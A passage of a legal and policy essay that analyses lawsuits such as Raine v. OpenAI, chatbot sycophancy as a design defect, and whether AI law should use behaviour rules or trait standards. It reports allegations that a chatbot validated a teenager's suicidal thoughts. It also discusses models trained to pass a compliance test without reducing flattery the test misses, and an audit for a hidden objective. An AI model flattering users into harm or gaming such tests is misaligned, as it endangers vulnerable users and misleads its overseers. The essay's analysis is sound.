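A harder problem is that an expert can rerun the model but not the user. Once the model gives a different reply, the user would have answered differently too, so the rest of the log no longer applies. An expert could have another AI model play the user, but the result would then depend partly on how that model behaves. Reruns are therefore strong evidence about a single reply but much weaker evidence about a relationship that developed over months.

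The expert also needs the exact version of the model, its system prompt and whatever the product had stored about the user. Many of the ChatGPT cases involve GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated several times and removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. A judge can order a company to keep an old version, but the duty to preserve evidence normally begins only when the company can expect a lawsuit.

The company may object that its weights and training data are trade secrets. Judges often respond by letting only outside experts see such material, under a promise of confidentiality. The outcome of the case could depend on how much the experts see. When four teams searched a model for its hidden objective, their level of access probably determined whether they found it.

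### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, after whom California named its chatbot law, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that GPT-4o drew him away from his family, validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. They attribute this to "deliberate design choices", including stored memory, human-like displays of empathy and "heightened sycophancy".

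Much of the Raines' evidence comes from OpenAI's own records. The company's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but nothing ended the conversations. ChatGPT did, however, refuse requests for copyrighted text. The Raines also count 1,275 mentions of suicide from ChatGPT, six times as many as from Adam. This count is weak evidence by itself, because a chatbot that kept recommending a suicide hotline would also have a high count.

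OpenAI's written guidelines are more informative. In 2022 they required the model to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with guidelines that the model should offer crisis resources but "not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 the company moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care.

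The Raines also use test scores. When testers asked GPT-4o one question at a time, it handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly in 100 percent of cases. GPT-4o's score fell to 73.5 percent in tests with several rounds of conversation, which OpenAI published with GPT-5. The lower score suggests that the first test missed the conditions in which Adam used the product, although it doesn't measure GPT-4o's success rate in ordinary use. OpenAI also acknowledged that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported.

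OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer, it argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and that he broke OpenAI's terms, which require parental consent for minors and forbid bypassing safeguards. In another case, over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense is harder to make in *Raine*, where OpenAI's own software had flagged the danger hundreds of times.

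The case has moved slowly. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued in February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped it with 11 other suits over the Raines' objection and paused all 12 until a trial judge took over. The lawyers seeking coordination argued that the first eight suits concerned the same version of the same product. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that in October the organization Tech Justice Law expected four new suits to join the group. The Raines' allegations remain unproven.

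### Whether a chatbot is a product

The Raines' main claim is strict product liability, under which a maker pays for harm from a defective product even if the maker was careful. That claim requires a product, and courts have often declined to treat words and ideas as products. For example, a cookbook's publisher is usually not strictly liable for a bad recipe.

The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* faced this question in May 2025. A 14-year-old boy had died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to chatbots that imitated *Game of Thrones* characters. The judge allowed the product claims to proceed, but only for defects in the app and not for the ideas or expression within it. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* explains, she also ruled that the First Amendment did not bar the claims at that stage, but left the company free to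 raise it later. The parties settled in January 2026, so she never had to decide the question.

Sycophancy is hard to place on either side of the line she drew between features of the app, such as a missing age check, and expression, such as a sentence praising a user's plan. A tendency to praise whatever users plan appears only in sentences, but it comes from how the company trained the model and persists across topics. A plaintiff who proves the tendency, rather than only quoting the worst sentence, has a better argument that the complaint is about design.

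### Sycophancy as a design defect

California has two tests for a defective design, and the Raines rely on both. Under the consumer test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. The Raines argue that nobody expects a chatbot to become a child's trusted confidant and then encourage self-harm, or expects its safety features to weaken during normal use.

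A jury could easily accept that. Mild flattery is different, because many users know that chatbots flatter. California courts also apply the consumer test only to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and OpenAI could argue that the test doesn't cover the training of a language model.

Under the other test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Jurors compare it with safer designs that were feasible at the time. The Raines point to the refusal rule of 2022, but that rule addresses only one kind of conversation and would not have helped Irwin, whose conversations were about physics. A person in distress might also take a flat refusal as rejection. For sycophancy itself, the natural alternative is a model trained to agree less. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than half as often as its predecessor. California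 lets plaintiffs in strict liability cases use such later improvements as evidence, though federal courts generally don't. OpenAI could reply that in April it did not yet know how to reduce sycophancy this much.

Neither test depends on whether OpenAI wanted a flattering model. The design is just as dangerous if the model became sycophantic because users clicked on flattering answers. Strict liability therefore suits an accidental trait better than the deleted California definition, which would have required prosecutors to show that engagement was a "primary purpose or effect" of the flattery.

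### Who has to prove what

The Raines must first show that the design was a substantial factor in Adam's death. Under a 1978 California Supreme Court decision, OpenAI then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Many other states leave that burden on the plaintiff, who has to propose a reasonable alternative design.

TIME reports that the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. Punitive damages require roughly that, but the design claim does not. The claim that OpenAI failed to warn users covers dangers that the company knew of or could have known of. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a related suit, partly because the risks a company knows of may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to the Daily Journal.

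Both sides will need experts on how the model behaves and on what drives a person to suicide. In federal court, an expert's opinion must rest on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. A proposed Rule 707, which a committee of federal judges published for comment in August 2025, would apply the same standard to machine output that a party offers without an expert. ChatGPT's replies to Adam would probably not fall under the rule, because they are the conduct in dispute. But if a lawyer had an AI model score 100,000 other conversations for sycophancy and gave the jury the total without an expert, the lawyer would have to show that the scoring was reliable. The rule would not bind California's courts, where *Raine* is pending.

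European claimants will soon have more help. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and counts medically recognized psychological harm as damage. Suppose a Spanish user develops delusions after months of conversation with a chatbot released in 2027. The case would go roughly as follows:

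1. The user presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the chat logs and a doctor's report.
2. The court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets.
3. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.
4. If the company complies but the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the user has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it.
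5. The company can rebut either presumption.

A court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Sycophancy will rarely look like an obvious malfunction, because the chatbot seems to be working well. The presumption for difficult cases matters more. It gives the company a reason to preserve and rerun old versions, since a good result could rebut the user's case. The user must still show that a defect is likely, and a few flattering replies may not be enough.

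### The attorneys general's suits

Eight US states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, four months after Florida did. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states filed separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite encouragement of delusions and suicide, dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data. They present the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. OpenAI has pointed to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states.

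To prove deception, the states need to identify what OpenAI told the public and show that it was misleading, but they do not need to trace one person's death to flattery. Test results from before a model's release would be good evidence because they show what the company knew when it made its promises. A rate of sycophancy would matter only if it contradicted one of those promises. Courts in nine states may now consider much the same evidence and describe the same chatbot differently.

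### Soh's warning

Soh, in *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions*, warned in 2023 that stories about an AI system's disposition are easy to shape toward a desired verdict. Soh illustrates this with a 1977 English case in which cricket balls kept landing in a family's garden. Lord Denning, who favored the cricket club, described the family as newcomers who did not love cricket. A judge on the other side, who had heard the same evidence, described the balls as "falling like thunderbolts from the heavens". Soh finds a similar split in lawsuits over defamatory search results. Judges who held Google responsible stressed that its engineers had designed the search engine to work as it did, while those who disagreed stressed that no human had chosen the results.

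Soh worries mainly that developers will blame a machine that supposedly acts on its own. Soh proposes establishing how the system works, identifying everyone who shaped its behavior, and dividing responsibility according to what each contributed. In *Raine*, however, the parents use the idea of character to blame the developer, saying that OpenAI gave ChatGPT a dangerous one. OpenAI trained the model, wrote its guidelines and ran the product, so Soh's method would lead to much the same defendant.

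The warning still applies to how both sides describe the evidence. In another case, an anonymous plaintiff's *Complaint* (2026) begins by alleging that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no". But by the Raines' account, it refused some users' requests, including Adam's request for a picture of a public figure. The Raines also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update it released two weeks after Adam died and soon withdrew. The admission may hint at how earlier versions behaved, but it is not about the version he used.

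Their claim that the sycophancy was deliberate has a similar weakness. The February 2025 guidelines they criticize also told the model not to be sycophantic, and OpenAI later conceded that it had not tracked sycophancy in its pre-release tests. That looks more like neglect than intent. A finding of neglect would hardly affect the design claim, but would make punitive damages harder to win.

OpenAI's account is selective too. A hundred referrals to help suggest a careful system only if one ignores what ChatGPT wrote between them. By stressing Adam's history and his breach of the terms of use, the company attributes the dangerous disposition to the boy rather than to its product.

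A judge could limit each side's reliance on storytelling by requiring it to state its claim in a form that reruns can test. The parties would agree on the disputed messages and on what counts as encouragement before anyone ran the model. If the version Adam used encouraged him in a large share of the reruns, the hundred referrals would be a weak answer. If it almost never did, the Raines would struggle to show that sycophancy was part of the design, however terrible the replies he received.

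## What the cases share, and when behavior rules work better

If the parties in *Raine* agreed on a definition of encouragement and measured how often it occurred in a thousand reruns, they would replace the word "sycophantic" with a rate. Legislators and officials have made similar replacements in many of the other cases.

| Trait and law | Who bears the duty | What officials or courts check | Sanction |
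|---|---|---|---|
| Careful driving (Britain's 2024 Act) | The company behind the car | Ten draft principles, and traffic infractions | Suspension or loss of authorization |
| Careful driving (UN Regulation No. 157) | The manufacturer | Braking, compared with formulas | No type approval |
| Reasonable care (negligence law) | The developer or deployer | Precautions before the injury | Damages |
| Loyalty (the Warner bill, not yet law) | The agent's provider | Records, complaints and patterns of violations | Fines, removal from the register |
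| Good faith (Delaware company law) | The directors | Their reasons, and whether they had a reporting system | Damages |
| Truth-seeking and neutrality (US federal purchasing) | The vendor | Policies, model cards and sometimes bias tests | Loss of the contract |
| Freedom from sycophancy (California's SB 1119) | The operator | Listed acts, and the measures against them | Up to $15,000 per child |
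| Freedom from sycophancy (product liability) | The maker | The design's risks, and safer alternatives | Damages |
| Propensities (the EU code) | The developer | Test results and a report to the AI Office | Under the AI Act, up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |

### From a trait to something an official can check

In much of the table, a trait requirement turns into a list of behaviors, a file of documents or a statistical benchmark once someone has to enforce it. California's legislators ended up with a list. A federal purchasing officer and the EU's AI Office each receive a file, and the AI Office's file has to include test results. Regulation No. 157 reduces careful braking to equations. Britain's draft principles fit the pattern only partly, because they form a list that an examiner still has to interpret.

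Negligence law does not fit. Judges have had nearly two centuries since the haystack case to replace "reasonable care" with a list of rules, and the US Supreme Court once tried to write part of that list. In 1927 it held that a driver who can't tell whether a train is coming must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. Seven years later it heard the case of a truck driver at a crossing where parked boxcars hid the track. Getting out would have been useless, since a train could have arrived while he walked back to the cab. The court retreated from its rule and let a jury decide whether he had been careful.

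Loyalty and good faith don't fit well either. Courts enforce loyalty mainly by forbidding conflicts of interest, so they look at the fiduciary's situation more than its behavior. In disputes over good faith, they still ask why someone acted.

The difference seems to depend mainly on timing, as it did with self-driving cars. An official who approves products in advance needs something to inspect and has to treat competing companies alike, and so faces more pressure to write down requirements than a court judging one past dispute. This pattern might change, because most of the evidence so far comes from the drafting of these laws, not their enforcement.

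### What rules and standards cost

Writing a list of behaviors takes work, and whether the work is worthwhile depends on how often people will use the list. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, pointed out that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for courts judging them afterwards. A rule is therefore cheaper overall when:

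R + n·r < S + n·s

R and S are the costs of writing the rule and the standard, r and s are the costs of applying each once, and n is the number of applications. Suppose a legislature wants chatbots to disclose to users that they are machines. Writing a rule that specifies exactly when and how a notice should appear costs 100, and writing the standard "inform users adequately" costs 10. Checking a case against the rule costs 1, and arguing about whether a notice met the standard costs 4.

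| Applications | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 50 |
| 30 | 130 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 4,010 |

The rule becomes cheaper above 30 applications, which is the extra cost of writing it (90) divided by what it saves each time (3).

Kaplow also argues that a standard can affect conduct less than a rule with the same aim, even if a court would eventually have interpreted the standard well. If a small shop can find out cheaply what a rule requires, it will probably comply. If it needs a lawyer to tell it what "adequately" means, it may guess instead of hiring one.

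### When a model can apply the standard itself

A popular chatbot might face a million situations a day that a law covers. With the costs above, a rule would cost about 1 million and a standard about 4 million, which strongly favors rules if a person handles every application. But during a conversation the model applies the law, and it may need little more computing time to follow a vague instruction than a precise one. If so, the cost of applying the law is about the same for a rule and a standard, and gives no reason to prefer either.

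The comparison then depends on how many disputes reach an inspector or a court. If 20 of the million conversations lead to such a dispute, the rule costs 120 and the standard costs 90, so the standard is cheaper even though the model has applied it a million times. Inspectors can use models too. If that reduced the cost of applying the standard to each dispute from 4 to 1.1, the rule would be cheaper only above 900 disputes.

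Variety also favors the standard. Suppose the million situations fall into 50,000 kinds that come up 20 times each. Even if people decided every case, a rule for any one kind would fall short of the 30 uses needed to justify writing it, while a single standard would cover all the kinds.

These savings are worth having only if models apply standards well. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5, which OpenAI has since superseded, a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Klerman and Spamann. A driver had injured his friend in a crash, and the judges had to choose between Kansas law, which caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which has no cap. Some judges had to follow a rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most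 significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both people lived. The judges gave the expected answer 52 percent of the time, while GPT-5 gave it every time under both the rule and the standard.

The experiment is a limited test of judgment, because the researchers designed the standard to have one correct answer. Posner and Saran acknowledge that some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of the discretion a standard gives them. They also describe a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some older models gave unstable answers to as many as half of the legal questions they were asked repeatedly. The newest reasoning models did best in Posner and Saran's own tests, so models may be becoming more stable but also more rigid.

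Ordinary people's sense of what is reasonable is a harder target than a choice between two states. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) examines whether models can approximate ordinary people's judgments about negligence, consent and the meaning of contracts. It concludes that the models improve on current methods enough to justify careful use in legal practice.

If a model always applies "reasonable care" in the same way, the standard has more or less become a set of rules. Casey and Niblett predicted something like this in 2016 and called the results "micro-directives". *VERDICT* (2026), which uses the idea in a system for predicting court judgments, describes them as combining a standard's sensitivity to context with a rule's clarity in advance. For a self-driving car, the duty to drive carefully might become an instruction to pass this van in this rain at no more than 30 km/h.

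But if the developer's model produces the instruction, the developer helps decide what the law requires of it. A regulator could reduce this problem by collecting a sample of the instructions and rejecting the bad ones. Over time, the approved instructions would become a rulebook, without a legislature having to write it.

The cost model also leaves out the cost of wrong decisions. If an AI model misjudges one situation in a thousand and each mistake costs 5, the standard costs an extra 5,000 over a million situations, which is fifty times the cost of writing the rule. Rules also cause mistakes, because they forbid some harmless acts and miss some harmful ones. For a widely used AI model, the choice depends much less on drafting costs than on which kind of law produces worse mistakes.

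### Where behavior rules work better

A legislature that can name the bad act should usually do so. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, generally oppose rigid rules for AI, but they make an exception for a user who asks a chatbot how to harm themselves. That risk is well understood, so a regulation could require the chatbot to give information about a crisis line. Colorado's chatbot law makes a similar distinction. As Tobey and colleagues explain, companies must take "technically feasible measures" to keep specified kinds of explicit sexual content from minors, but only "reasonable measures" against responses that simulate emotional dependence. The first standard seems stricter, since a feasible measure can still cost more than a court would think reasonable. Legislators could apply it to the sexual content because they could describe that content.

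Rules also suit acts that must never happen. Suppose a developer shows that its model is responsible enough to explain how to make a nerve agent only once in 10 million requests for help with chemistry. One such answer could kill thousands of people, so a failure rate that would be excellent for almost any other trait is still too high. A flat prohibition lets a regulator require a separate filter that blocks the answer whatever the model's character, and act after a single violation without having to prove a tendency. The filter will sometimes refuse a legitimate chemist, but that harm is small by comparison. Most of the 12 state chatbot laws are similarly strict about suicide. Tobey and colleagues note that these laws usually make a crisis protocol a condition of offering the chatbot at all, whereas many of the other duties require only reasonable measures.

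Clear notice matters most to companies that can't study the model themselves. Colorado, for example, restricts chatbots from presenting themselves as health care providers, dietitians or lawyers. The manager of a small clinic that rents a chatbot to answer patients' questions can test for that in an afternoon, but could do little to carry out a duty to ensure that the chatbot is "suitably humble". A large developer has less excuse for failing to meet a vague duty, because it has staff to interpret the duty and the means to test for compliance.

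A behavior rule is also safer when the official applying the law may be biased. An official judging whether a model's answers on immigration are neutral can easily mistake agreement with their own views for neutrality. There is much less room for favoritism in checking whether the vendor published its system prompt. Such a rule achieves less, but a government's opponents may reasonably prefer it to a more ambitious trait requirement that the government gets to interpret.

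### Where traits work better

Rules are weakest in situations that nobody foresaw. Suppose a company sells a household agent that orders groceries, and an update later connects it to a pill dispenser. If a confused patient asks for a second dose, a duty of care already covers the request, even though the rules were written only for grocery orders. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025), which argues for a standard in copyright law, notes that courts often prefer standards for new technology because its effects are uncertain and precise rules can quickly go out of date.

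Companies and models can also follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, as the kettle seller did by replacing commissions with an advertising contract. Sometimes this happens without anyone intending it. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable in AI systems. A model may still learn to discriminate from postal codes, which often correlate with race. The ban could make discrimination worse if it kept developers from using data on race to check for it. A requirement that the system not discriminate, by whatever route, avoids this.

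Some harms appear only across many acts. Suppose a job-search assistant suggests jobs paying $58,000 on average to women and $63,000 on average to equally qualified men. Each suggestion suits the person who receives it, and no user sees anything wrong. A rule prohibiting particular messages wouldn't prevent this, because the harm lies in the difference between the two averages. An auditor could find that difference by submitting the same résumé under men's and women's names a few thousand times. A chatbot that agrees with its user a little too readily every day for a year also does harm that can't be traced to any one message.

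These conditions often conflict within one product. A companion chatbot can do things that a legislature can easily name, such as claiming to be a doctor, but it can also do harm gradually through many agreeable replies. Lawmakers can use a different kind of rule for each problem.

### General duties, examples and safe harbors

Regulators of dangerous industries have combined different designs for decades. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, sorted safety regulations by two distinctions. A regulation can address one part of a problem (micro) or the whole of it (macro), and it can prescribe the means or the end. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) explains the resulting four types. Applied to manipulation by chatbots, they might look like this:

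| | Means | End |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Turn off push notifications for children | Side with both parties to the same dispute in fewer than 5 percent of tests |
| Macro | Run a program to find and reduce manipulation | Do not manipulate users |

A trait requirement comes closest to a macro end. Coglianese's example is the duty to "keep workplace free from recognized hazards". US workplace law has had such a duty since 1970, alongside many specific safety standards. Inspectors normally rely on a specific standard if there is one, and use the general duty for hazards that no standard covers.

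EU consumer law has a similar structure. It prohibits unfair commercial practices in general and adds a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, such as falsely telling shoppers that an offer is about to end. Traders can learn from the blacklist what to avoid, and the general ban still covers any new unfair practice they invent.

SB 1119 briefly had this design, until the Assembly removed the general duty on unreasonable risks to minors and kept the list. That duty might have covered the chatbot that simply tells the girl she is right to drop her friend. Lawmakers who choose this design should state that the list is not complete. Otherwise, a company can argue that anything left off it is legal.

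A safe harbor keeps the law's broad duty but protects companies that follow a published standard. US copyright law does this for online platforms, which can avoid damages for what their users upload if they meet conditions such as removing material after a valid complaint. A sycophancy law could similarly presume that a company has taken reasonable care if its chatbot passes an agreed test that presents the same disputes from each side. A startup would then know what was enough, and a company with a better method could still use it.

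The danger is that developers will do only what the safe harbor requires. A developer could train its model to pass the agreed test without reducing flattery that the test doesn't measure. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* also warns that dominant companies may shape industry guidelines to suit themselves. It would help if an independent body kept the test questions secret and replaced them regularly, and if the protection ended once a company learned of a harm that the test doesn't detect. Like negligence law, however, the second precaution gives companies a reason not to look for such harms.

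### Rules about how a company manages risk

Coglianese and Crum favor macro means, or management-based regulation. The regulator requires the company to identify what could go wrong, write procedures to prevent it, check whether they work and revise them, but doesn't specify what the AI system must do. Outside auditors or officials can examine the plans. Coglianese and Crum compare this to a dog's leash, which lets the dog explore but only works if someone holds the other end, whereas a roadside guardrail has to be in the right place before the accident.

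Coglianese and Crum illustrate the method with a 2018 crash in Arizona, where a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road at night. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but could not consistently classify her as a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. The safety driver was allegedly watching television on a phone. Nobody could easily have written a rule in advance for that sequence of misclassifications. They suggest that a required outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night.

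The approach fits general-purpose models because the developer knows far more about them than any official does. For narrower systems, Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests. They would expect a car's AI-assisted brakes to pass the same test as any other brakes. Regulation No. 157 treats lane-keeping systems this way.

The EU code and Colorado's proposed rules on chatbots already work partly this way. In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch would make such procedures the center of AI law. Herbosch argues that adding narrow documentation and accountability requirements to existing law would do more good at less cost than sweeping ethical mandates.

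There is some evidence that the approach works elsewhere. Coglianese and Crum cite a study by Bennear (2007), which found lower toxic emissions in US states that required factories to plan for preventing pollution, and one by Minor and Parrett (2017), which found fewer foodborne illnesses after regulators required food companies to plan for safety hazards. Officials can count both kinds of harm every year, which makes it easier to notice when a company isn't following its plan. For rare disasters, the National Academies' *Summary Assessment* warns that the effect of regulation can be hard to discern, and it suggests tracking near misses instead. For an AI agent, these might include unauthorized payments that a filter blocked.

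The National Academies also found that people often rely on anecdotes when they claim one type of regulation is better than another, and that systematic research comparing the types is lacking. Regulators in the industries they studied usually combined management requirements with specific rules. Combining them seems right for AI as well, because a company can keep excellent records of a process that fails.

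### Evidence from nursing homes

In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) tested the common assumption that inspectors enforce precise rules more consistently than vague ones. They studied nursing homes, where regulators have long tried to protect hard-to-define things such as dignity. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards, one of which called for a "homelike environment". The year before, US homes faced more than 500 federal rules, and with state rules added, most American inspectors were checking over a thousand.

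Braithwaite and Braithwaite expected the Australian standards to produce inconsistent ratings. They had an experienced nurse inspect each of 50 homes at the same time as the official team, without discussing the findings. The reliability coefficient for total scores was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Even when rating whether the environment was homelike, the nurse and the team agreed in 88 percent of homes. In a US study, two teams inspected 21 homes in Tennessee a day apart. The second team found twice as many violations overall, but cited only 25 percent of those the first had cited.

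The researchers based their explanation on 103 inspections they watched in the two countries. Nobody can keep a thousand rules in mind, so American inspectors formed an overall impression and then searched for a rule that matched it. One said that inspectors used about 10 percent of the state rules repeatedly and never used most of them. They might record the same problem as one violation, three or none, depending on how hard they searched. Legislators had written the long list to limit inspectors' discretion, but it had the opposite effect. Australian teams discussed all 31 standards one by one and had to give the home's managers reasons for each rating.

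The contrast is probably smaller than it appears from these figures, because the two studies measured agreement differently. If two teams check the same 500 rules and each cites 20 violations, with 5 in common, only 25 percent of each team's citations match, but the teams agree on 470 rules, or 94 percent. Still, easy passes don't fully explain the Australian result, because homes often failed the standards, and the nurse and the teams agreed about failures as often as about passes.

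The nursing home comparison also doesn't show whether the Australian standards did better because they were broad or because there were only 31 of them. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate question from whether lawmakers settle its content in advance, and the two countries' standards differ in both. In an early Wisconsin study, pairs of American professionals who rated homes on just 11 criteria reached a reliability of 0.78, which suggests that the number of standards matters a good deal.

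If the main problem was the number of rules, it may be less of a problem for AI, because software can check every transcript against a thousand rules without skipping the unpopular ones. A human official would still have to decide which violations were serious, and could pick among them much as the American inspectors did.

Australia had another advantage that AI regulators mostly lack. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the standards together, and 93 percent of the homes' directors of nursing had taken a course on them. People can settle much of their disagreement about what "dignity" means through such negotiation and training. It would be harder to agree on what "ideological neutrality" means, because the parties have political reasons to differ.

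The AI Office could repeat the nursing home experiment with its own code of practice. Two teams of evaluators would independently rate the same model on each of the ten propensities and then compare their ratings. If they agreed about deception but not about "misalignment with human values", the office would have grounds to keep deception as a trait and replace misalignment with a list of acts.
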